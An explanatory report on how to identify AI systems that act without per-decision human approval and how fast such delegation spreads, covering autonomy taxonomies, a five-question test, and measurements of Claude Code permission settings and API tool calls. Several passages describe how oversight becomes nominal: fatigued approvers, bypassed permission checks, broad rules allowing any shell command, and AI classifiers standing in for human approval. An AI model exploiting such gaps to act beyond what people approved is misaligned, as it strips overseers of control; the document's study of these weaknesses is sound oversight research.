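# AI systems that act without a human in the loop: how to identify them and how fast they may spread

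## What it means to take the human out of the loop

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes the human out of the loop when it makes a decision and carries it out without waiting for a person to approve it. The phrase comes from work on aircraft, weapons and remote-controlled machinery, and it now also covers software that answers customers, edits files and moves money. Organisations usually decide whether a person must still give approval for one kind of decision at a time, and those choices together determine how common unapproved decisions become and how soon.

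### The steps of a decision

When a customer asks a shop for a £40 refund on a broken kettle, a person or some software first gathers the facts: the order, the date, a photograph and the customer's earlier claims. The second step is to choose an answer, which might be a full refund, a replacement or a refusal. The third is to authorise that answer, and the fourth is to make any payment. Afterwards, a manager may check a sample of the week's refunds.

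A person can be involved in any of these steps. A clerk may do all five, or leave the gathering to software and do the rest. Software may also gather and choose, then show the clerk one proposed answer and an "approve" button. This is per-decision approval, which means a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. Without this requirement, the clerk can still watch the queue or read the sample on Friday, but the system makes the payment without waiting for approval.

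Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) similarly divided automation into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and proposed that designers choose how far to automate each. Their list has no separate class for authorisation, but it should, because an organisation can automate all four and still leave authorisation to people.

There are three arrangements:

- Human in the loop: the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. The refund waits for the clerk.
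- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The refund goes out unless the clerk stops it.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts by itself, and nobody is in a position to step in before the action takes effect. The manager who reads about the refund on Friday may recover the money, but could not have prevented the payment.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) makes nearly the same distinctions. For forecasting purposes, a system is autonomous if it carries out consequential decisions without a person approving each one, whether or not someone is watching.

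Watching a system is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the person watching may notice an error only after it has done harm. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, describes the American Aegis and Patriot missile defences, which have wartime modes that engage incoming threats without further action from the operator. The operator can shut the system down, but may not know that it is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong target. Similarly, a clerk who notices a run of faulty refunds at the thirtieth payment is too late to stop the first twenty-nine.

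The approve button also has limits when software gathers the facts and the clerk has no other way of learning them, because the software has already partly determined the decision. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011) raises this issue about any machine that filters the options before a person picks one, and asks who then holds the power.

### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do, while autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Neither implies the other, but they are easy to confuse because people tend to trust capable machines to do more on their own.

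Scharre and Horowitz use the thermostat to show that a machine's complexity and its independence from a controller are separate properties. A mechanical thermostat can only switch the heating on or off at a set temperature, but it does so all winter in an empty house without anyone's approval. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, may be able to read forty emails from a customer in Portuguese, find the relevant clause in the warranty and notice that the photograph shows a different kettle. It still has no autonomy over refunds if a clerk at the shop must approve every message and payment before it goes out.

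*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, applies the point to current software. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day, while one with far more tools often stops to ask its user for feedback. The essay treats autonomy as a choice developers make, and defines five levels that they could give the same agent.

The stakes of a task are separate from whether a human is in the loop. A toaster and a landmine both work by a simple mechanical switch, and both run without a human once someone has set them going. They differ in the task they perform, which is why Scharre and Horowitz think it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function. A self-driving car, for example, may choose its own lane while the passenger chooses the destination. A thermostat also acts autonomously, but its decisions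 are not consequential enough for it to count as an autonomous system in this report.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people steer remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Engineers could not yet build fully autonomous robots, so the study set out the options between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to the computer. Later writers condensed its long table into ten lines. The right-hand column of the table below applies each line to the kettle.

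| Level | What the computer does | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk handles the claim alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists every permitted answer |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Software lists two likely answers |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software recommends paying £40 |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Software pays when the clerk clicks |
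| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Software pays in ten minutes unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Software pays and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Software pays and keeps a record |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Software pays and reports the cases it selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Software pays and reports nothing |

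For counting unapproved decisions, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than the other eight steps, because it is where per-decision approval ends. Up to level 5, nothing happens without a person's approval. At level 6, the person is on the loop, able to veto an action but no longer required to approve it. From level 7, a payment system sends the money before the clerk hears of it.

Johnson and colleagues think the condensed list has misled people. The original table separated requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person afterwards, and its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers nevertheless applied it to whole jobs and teams, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The scale of the task also matters, because almost any machine is fully autonomous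 if one defines its task narrowly enough. A claim about autonomy therefore means little until somebody specifies the decision.

Driving has its own scale, set out in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), known as J3016. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automated driving wherever a human could drive. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must supervise continuously. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a human must take over after an alert or an evident fault. At Level 4, the car also drives itself under defined conditions, but no human needs to be ready to take over. The 2021 edition used names such as "Partial Driving Automation" and "Conditional Driving Automation", which the September 2026 edition replaced with short descriptions of what the human has to do.

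Military planners gave the phrase its present form. The *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, the U.S. Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, predicted that humans would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The loop was the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the planners expected machines to complete in millionths of a second or less by 2047. But political and military leaders would first have to resolve whether a machine may make lethal decisions, and commanders would then set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission.

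Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted weapons by whether humans are in, on or out of the loop, and argued for a ban on the fully autonomous ones. The US weapons directive of the same year made a similar division in different terms, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted.

SAE and Human Rights Watch define a person's role in an automated system differently, and the difference matters well beyond cars and weapons. SAE goes by the role the design assigns, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference. Its report quotes the military writer Peter W. Singer on the C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, whose operator has half a second to overrule it. SAE's rule is easier to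 apply because the answer is in the design documents. The Human Rights Watch rule is better for finding out how many decisions people really control, but it requires someone to check what the supervisor does.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace today's use of "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, a person who authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, a person whose responses are used for further training. A clerk who clicks "approve" may fill all three roles at once.

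### What language-model agents changed

Software paid refunds without a person approving each one long before language models existed. A programmer could write a rule that paid any claim under £20 made within fourteen days of purchase. Someone had to approve the rule in advance and foresee the cases it would cover. Such a rule is automatic rather than autonomous under a distinction drawn by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch quotes. He calls a machine automatic if it follows a programmed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, and autonomous if it works in open, unstructured surroundings.

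An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Agents built on language models take instructions in plain language and work out the intermediate steps themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions agents that fix software bugs, shop online and operate a computer much as a person would. A shop could use one agent to handle a claim about a kettle, a late delivery and a supplier's invoice, without commissioning a separate program for each.

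Earlier automation spread slowly partly because someone had to build it task by task. A general agent removes much of that work, so adoption could be faster. Many agents pause and ask their user for approval before acting, but an organisation may be able to turn this off just by changing the permissions.

However, nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing cannot cover every possible sequence of actions, and that thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most organisations could afford. One reason to keep the clerk is that the agent can go wrong in ways nobody thought to test, whereas a careful programmer might need only an afternoon to find the few ways the old refund rule could go wrong.

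### The forecasting question

A forecast about human approval is mostly a forecast about diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through its possible users and uses rather than its invention. The word "transition" can refer to three different points in that spread: the first lawful use, the point at which most decisions in a field go ahead without human approval, or a visible change in the economy, such as a shift in employment or output.

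Autonomous systems can be in use long before they become the majority. In 1980, the US Navy first put the Phalanx on a ship, a gun that can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. By 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found, at least thirty countries had defensive systems that could act with only human supervision. In the same period, however, Scharre wrote that a person still chose the target for most weapons. Engineering alone does not explain the delay, because few weapons resembled the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radars on its own, even though its technology was not especially complicated. Dating the transition by first use would therefore put it in 1980, at least thirty-five years earlier than dating it by majority use.

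"Years" and "decades" are just as loose, because the length of a transition depends on which events mark its start and end. Suppose, with invented dates, that a country's insurers first legally let a system settle claims without human approval in 2027, that most claims are settled this way by 2035, and that the effect shows in national statistics in 2050. Three forecasters could agree on all of these dates and still report that the transition took eight years (from first use to majority use), twenty-three years (from first use to the statistics), or seventy-two years (from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report to the statistics).

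The majority meaning is the most useful of the three, because a single pilot project can satisfy the test of first use, and the economy changes for many reasons unrelated to human approval. The question is then when more than half of the consequential decisions in a named field and country will go ahead without a human approving each one. Counting from December 2026, "years" can mean by the end of 2036 and "decades" not before the end of 2046. An outcome between those dates would prove neither side right.

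Even the meaning of "more than half" depends on what is counted. If a shop pays 900 refunds of £20 without human approval and sends 100 refunds of £500 to a clerk for approval, the unapproved refunds make up 90% of the decisions but only about 26% of the money refunded.

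## How to tell whether a system acts without approval

The label "human in the loop" is not enough to identify unapproved decisions, because it covers several different roles. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven things the person may be doing: setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream of activity, intervening while the system runs, inspecting the finished product or investigating an incident. Only a person who confirms every transaction approves each decision.

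### Five questions

The questions below apply to one kind of decision at a time, because the same software may need approval for payments but not for emails.

1. Who authorises each action? If a rule, another AI system or nobody does, the system is autonomous for that decision. If a person must approve each action, a human may be in the loop, depending on the next two answers.
2. Does the person have the time, information and authority to refuse? If not, the approval is nominal, meaning that the organisation formally requires it but it rarely stops anything.
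3. What happens if nobody answers? If the action waits or lapses, the person is in the loop. If it goes ahead, the person has at most a veto, and is on the loop.
4. How wide is the range of actions, and can anyone undo them? The answer shows whether the decision is consequential, and whether someone watching could step in soon enough to matter.
5. Who sets the goals and limits beforehand? This does not change the verdict, but it shows what control people keep once they stop approving each action.

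Judging whether a person can really refuse takes the most work. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to change what happens. Time is the easiest to check. A clerk who approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If reading the order and looking at the photograph takes three minutes, the clerk cannot be reviewing most of them properly. Authority is harder to check from outside, because a clerk may have a "refuse" button but also a manager who complains whenever anyone uses it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

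An assessor can leave a system's request for approval unanswered and see what it does. If software asks a clerk to approve a refund but pays it after ten minutes with no reply, it does not need approval, even if the clerk usually clicks "approve" within a minute.

A shop cannot unsend an email to 5,000 customers, though it could ask for a £40 payment back. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency off-switches and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. A person watching the system is out of the loop if an action takes effect before they can react, even if their job is to oversee it.

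Limits set beforehand are a form of control. The shop's owner may cap refunds at £50 or forbid the agent to write to suppliers, but approving a limit is different from approving each action within it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at set points, based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

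### Levels based on the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang name five levels after the role each leaves to the user.

| Level | The user's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Start or approve every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
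| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work | Give advice and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent plans and acts | Supply passwords, clear obstacles and approve consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and acts | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

To show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, they imagine giving an agent the same request at every level of autonomy, without changing its model or tools. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. An approver supplies a few logins and confirms the format of the final document. An observer receives a finished report that includes data analysis.

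The example shows that developers can make a strong agent ask before every step, but capability may still affect what they choose. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes a rival scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as capability improves. The two views are compatible if capability limits how far an agent can usefully act alone and developers choose a level at or below that limit.

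The autonomy test that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose does not fully separate an agent's ability from the limits its developer sets. An assessor first runs the agent without any help from a user, then adds approvals, then advice, until the agent succeeds often enough. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level of autonomy. A weak agent that needs advice would therefore get the same level as a strong one whose developer made it stop and ask for advice.

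The scale requires approval of consequential actions at level 4 but not at level 5. However, an agent at level 4 must recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang admit this may be difficult. If it misclassifies a large payment as routine, the payment goes out unapproved. The scale also has no obvious place for a system that acts after ten minutes unless someone objects, because level 4 requires approval and level 5 offers only an off-switch.

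Forecasters may well see these levels in company documents, since *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting in-house agents by risk, has adopted them. They need to know which scale a label comes from, because "consultant" has two meanings. As *Defining AI Agents* shows, Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that contributes only when a human calls on it, whereas at level 3 in the table above, the human is the consultant and the agent leads.

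### Levels based on who controls the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, a "simple processor", the program only displays what the model writes, such as a draft reply to a customer. In a "router", the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written, such as refund or replacement. At the "tool call" level, the model chooses a function and its inputs, such as a payment function and an amount of £40. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop, and a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

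This ranking does not measure whether a system needs approval to act. A router could settle thousands of claims a day without approval, while an agent that writes its own code might need a person's approval before running any of it.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents because people would give up control over them. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block contact with outside parties. A fully autonomous agent can write its own code, which could create a security breach that nobody foresaw. They used product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles to assess how autonomy affects fourteen values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grew with autonomy, but so did many of the risks, and they found no clear benefit in giving up human control entirely. They also cite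 a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

The paper also reports the arguments of those who support full autonomy, who say that such systems could offset human error and that more general AI could help with problems such as climate change. Feng, McDonald and Zhang see narrower uses for agents at their highest level, in work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse and in closed environments where the agent cannot affect the outside world. The 1980 alarm is good evidence for human checks on irreversible decisions, but it has little to do with writing code, since a simple program with one fixed function could launch a missile.

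These works disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* reports that none are in operation, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at level 5. Any coding agent that writes and runs programs would reach the top level in the table by Mitchell and colleagues, although their written definition also requires the code to go "beyond predefined constraints".

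### Scoring an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess agents by reading the code that connects a language model to its tools, without running the agents. They score the code for impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions the agent can take and the environment it can reach. Oversight covers how agents interact with one another, whether they consult a human, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. Each of these five attributes gets a lower, middle or higher autonomy score.

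Three researchers tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. One AutoGen setting controls whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Seven applications received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight received it for actions. The applications were popular or otherwise notable, and some were platforms for building other agents, so their scores can't be used to estimate how common unapproved action is in general. The scorers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was similar for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools.

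The method takes little effort and could cover many programs, but a setting can be misleading. An agent that asks for input after every step may still continue without a person's answer if its developer has added an automatic reply after a delay. An agent that consults its user may also direct other agents that never do. Reading the code also can't establish whether the user is paying attention, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang criticise the method for missing how users and agents interact. The method works best as a first way to sort systems, before someone watches them in use.

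### Four cases

A driverless taxi is autonomous for nearly all of its driving, even if it can call remote staff for help. Waymo (2024) says the car's own software is "in control of the vehicle at all times". In the most complex situations staff can propose a path, but the software evaluates it first, according to a Waymo statement quoted by The Autopian. Futurism reports about 70 staff on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is far too few to approve each lane change. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that cars from several of them typically pull over if contact fails. Staff therefore don't approve ordinary manoeuvres, but an answer from them can work much like an approval. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a stopped Waymo car that sent staff a question about whether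 a school bus had its signals on. An employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Outsiders don't know how often cars depend on such answers, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator.

A coding agent whose actions are screened by another model is also autonomous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a model, a classifier that checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software refuses an action if the classifier gives no verdict, but the approval it needs is still a model's and not a person's. The agent can take a wide range of actions, including editing files, running commands and using the network, and some of the damage it could do is permanent.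 Users can write rules beforehand that block certain actions or require their own approval, and they are in the loop for the actions they must approve. Otherwise, a developer at the keyboard is on the loop, while one who leaves the agent working overnight is out of it.

Suppose a lender's software refuses a £9,000 loan, and the applicant can appeal to an employee. The system is autonomous because nobody approves the refusal and it stands if the applicant does nothing. The employee is out of the loop because the refusal takes effect before any appeal. The employee may have ample time, information and authority to reverse it, but the reversal may come too late for an applicant who needed the money quickly. Appeals also rarely correct loans granted by mistake, since few people appeal against a loan they should not have received. The lender still sets the limits, such as the credit score an applicant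 must reach. Mitchell and colleagues would rank this software low, as a router, because it only chooses between two options. Cihon and colleagues would probably give it a low autonomy score for its actions but the highest score for human involvement, which better reflects how the lender makes its decisions.

Suppose software issues prescriptions and a doctor reviews them every evening. If the doctor is ill, the prescriptions go out anyway, so this system is autonomous too. Whether the doctor is on the loop or out of it depends on when a prescription takes effect. If the pharmacy holds all orders until the next morning, the doctor can cancel a dangerous one and is on the loop. If the patient takes the first tablet at lunch, the doctor is out of the loop for that dose, but may be able to stop the rest of the course. Gaube and colleagues would call a cancellation before any harm "real-time oversight".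 They would call the review "systemic oversight" if developers used the doctor's findings to correct the software, which protects later patients. A short list of permitted medicines would limit the harm, but whoever wrote the list has not approved any particular prescription.

### Where the schemes disagree

The table applies each scheme to four arrangements that are especially hard to classify. It leaves out the 2025 levels of Mitchell and colleagues because those levels do not depend on approval.

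| Arrangement | The five questions | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Human involvement, as Cihon and colleagues would score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action without real review | In the loop, but nominal | Level 1 or 4, depending on who plans | Lowest autonomy |
| A person approves a plan but not its steps | In the loop for the plan, usually autonomous for the steps | No single level | Probably middle |
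| Another AI approves every action | Autonomous | Level 4, if that AI also made the request | Highest autonomy |
| A person samples actions afterwards | Out of the loop | Level 5 | Highest autonomy |

Approval often starts to become nominal when users get tired. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one prompt after another to keep an agent working, and gradually stop paying attention. These users are supposed to oversee the task, but they also want it finished. They are also more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view.

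A high approval rate does not prove that approval is nominal, since a clerk who approves 98 sound refunds and stops two fraudulent ones is doing the job well. A better test is whether reviewers stop actions that are known to be wrong. In an experiment by Anthropic, most of the testers approved a dangerous command. Nominal approval would count as full autonomy under Human Rights Watch's rule for weapons, but under SAE's rule for cars, which goes by assigned roles, the reviewer would still be in the loop. A forecaster should count nominal approval separately, because the reviewer has less control than ordinary approval implies but could start refusing tomorrow without any change to the software.

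Approving a plan can involve more thought than approving single actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. Experienced developers still tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what an agent will do, according to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. A workable test is whether the approver could have named the action from the plan. Someone who approves "refund £40 to the customer with the broken kettle" has approved that refund, but someone who approves "settle this week's claims" has approved only the goal and left the agent to decide on the refunds.

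When another AI gives the approval, no human authorises the action, even if the check makes it safer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. One agent could therefore assign work to a second and approve its payments, which would put the second at level 4 even if no person saw the payments. Claude Code also fits level 4, but its user is a person, whom it contacts when it cannot make progress. A forecaster who relied on the level alone would not know whether the user was a person or an AI. An AI reviewer may well catch more errors than a person would, which is a reason to drop human approval, but the AI's approval should not be counted as human approval.

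An organisation that samples refunds after payment can learn how often its system goes wrong, but it cannot stop the refunds it samples. Suppose instead that the software holds the week's 500 refunds until a manager has read 20 and released the batch. The manager has formally authorised every payment but read only 4% of them, so approval of the other 480 is nominal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists batch review as a form of human oversight, so the shop could describe all 500 refunds as subject to human oversight.

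## How to measure how much is already delegated

After learning to recognise decisions that no human approved, a forecaster needs to find out how common they already are. Most published figures count something other than decisions, which can greatly change the answer.

### What to count

Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds and stock. In one month it takes 2,000 actions: 1,500 look-ups and messages, 400 refunds averaging £25, and 100 supplier orders averaging £1,900. A manager must approve the supplier orders but nothing else. The agent runs one session a day for 25 days and places four orders in each.

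| Unit | Without approval | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% |
| Decisions to spend money | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| Money spent | £10,000 of £200,000 | 5% |
| Sessions | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Firms with any unapproved spending | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All five figures are correct. Actions are the easiest to count because software logs them, but most are harmless look-ups. Money reflects the stakes better, although a few large orders dominate the total, and a prescription or a letter of apology is hard to price. The number of sessions depends on when people start and stop the software, so the same work could produce a different count if it were split up differently. A count of firms gives this shop the same weight as one that has dropped approval altogether.

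For a forecast about consequential decisions, 80% is the figure to use here. The 5% should be reported with it, because it shows that the manager still approves nearly all the spending.

### Anthropic's February 2026 study

Cihon and colleagues scored agents' code without running the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at agents in use between late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. The calls came through the company's public API, which customers use to build Claude models into their own software. The researchers could see each call's context but could not link calls into whole jobs. For Claude Code, the company's coding agent, they could follow a session from start to finish. Privacy rules kept them from reading the data themselves, so they had a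 Claude model classify it.

Claude Code users manually approved fewer actions as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. At the time, the software asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit preferences they already had.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. The study counts a turn as the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving actions (being in the loop) to monitoring them (being on the loop). But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still let about 91% of turns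 run without interruption, and it is unclear from the data how many of those turns anyone was watching. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

In the API sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a much looser test than approval of each decision. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. When the researchers checked the classifier, it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. One cause was software that analysed a message from someone who was not directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, which would mean that at least 27% of calls had no human involved. The true share could be lower, because a customer's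 staff may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

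About 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible call could be much higher, because one job can involve many calls. For example, if an agent makes 124 look-ups and then sends one email in each job, every job includes an irreversible call, even though only 0.8% of the agent's calls are irreversible.

The classifier also scored calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks that a system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

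### The deployment overhang

The study's most important claim for a forecaster concerns the gap between what agents could do alone and what people let them do, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". If the gap is large, action without human approval could spread quickly even if models don't improve, because users would only have to change their settings.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one in a thousand Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic argues that model capability alone doesn't explain the rise, because it was smooth and didn't jump with each new release. It also cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Among Anthropic's staff,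 the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

None of this measures the overhang directly. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, and a firm may have good reason to supervise a system that fails half the time. A short turn may mean that the user had a small job or that the agent finished it quickly. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, so the mix of users matters too. Anthropic's staff may have intervened less because newer models needed less help, in which case the fall in interventions reflects rising capability rather than capability that had been going unused.

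The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have promoted a similar view. All three companies sell AI, so they have a commercial interest in promoting this view. An overhang probably exists in coding, because many users relax the controls once they know the tool. Its size is unknown, and a direct test would have to compare the harm the same agent causes on the same tasks with and without approval.

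### Later measurements

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much.

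These percentages cannot be added because one counts sessions and the other counts users, and the same person may appear in both. The existence of a rule also does not show how often the agent relies on it. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, which would take it past 70% by December 2026. But in August Anthropic made an automated check the default, and that mode sets aside the broadest rules. Since then, a rise in unapproved sessions has reflected the vendor's choice of default as well as users' trust.

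Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts decisions, which is closer to the right unit. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to around ten actions. The number was about eight when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

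However, this measure records who chose an action, not who authorised it. A developer who reads and approves every command Claude selects makes few execution decisions but is fully in the loop. Another developer might make most of the planning decisions by writing a detailed plan, then turn off approval and leave Claude to run unattended.

The figures also leave out non-interactive use, where nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined fifty published designs for making a coding agent work towards a goal and check its own results. Only one relied mainly on a human to check the results, although people still most often started the agent by hand. The designs came from a public catalogue, so we can't tell from them how many people use them.

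The choice of product also affects delegation. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic rated the autonomy of conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork (an agent for office work). About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from differences in what they produced. When the product was a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

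A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same class of model. This fits the idea of an overhang, since people delegated more without a more capable class of model. But people also chose which product to use, and someone who writes blog posts with a coding tool may be unusually keen to delegate. The scale measures how much judgement the AI exercises, so a translation scores low even if the software publishes it before anyone reads it.

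### Evidence that points the other way

Some measures of delegation have fallen. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies use as "automated" when a person hands over a task with little further input, and "augmented" when the person and the AI work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API was automated, compared with about 50% of use on its chat service, Claude.ai. By the next edition, according to The Decoder, automated use on Claude.ai had fallen to 45%, and the share of conversations in which users gave Claude a task and asked nothing further had dropped from 39% to 32%. Anthropic found that API use was still mostly automated, but in the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had "decreased sharply" there as well.

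The fall in the API data may partly reflect how the Index labels tasks. Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into small calls that the Index labels as separate tasks. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. The same edition of the Index found that sales outreach and automated trading, which both need little human involvement, had at least doubled their shares of API use in three months. The fall is therefore weak evidence that businesses were restoring human approval. The decline on Claude.ai does not have this labeling problem, but it mostly concerns conversations in which the user receives an answer and decides what to do with it.

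The findings on experienced users in the March edition and the February study can both be true, even of the same person, though they appear to conflict. In the March edition, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work through it in several rounds. In the February study, experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions. A developer who lets the agent run every command without asking for approval, but returns ten times to change the design, no longer approves each decision and would still count as a collaborator in the Economic Index.

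VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked firms more directly about approval of production changes, which alter the live systems that a business runs on. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the answers from organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of them either allowed some production changes based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

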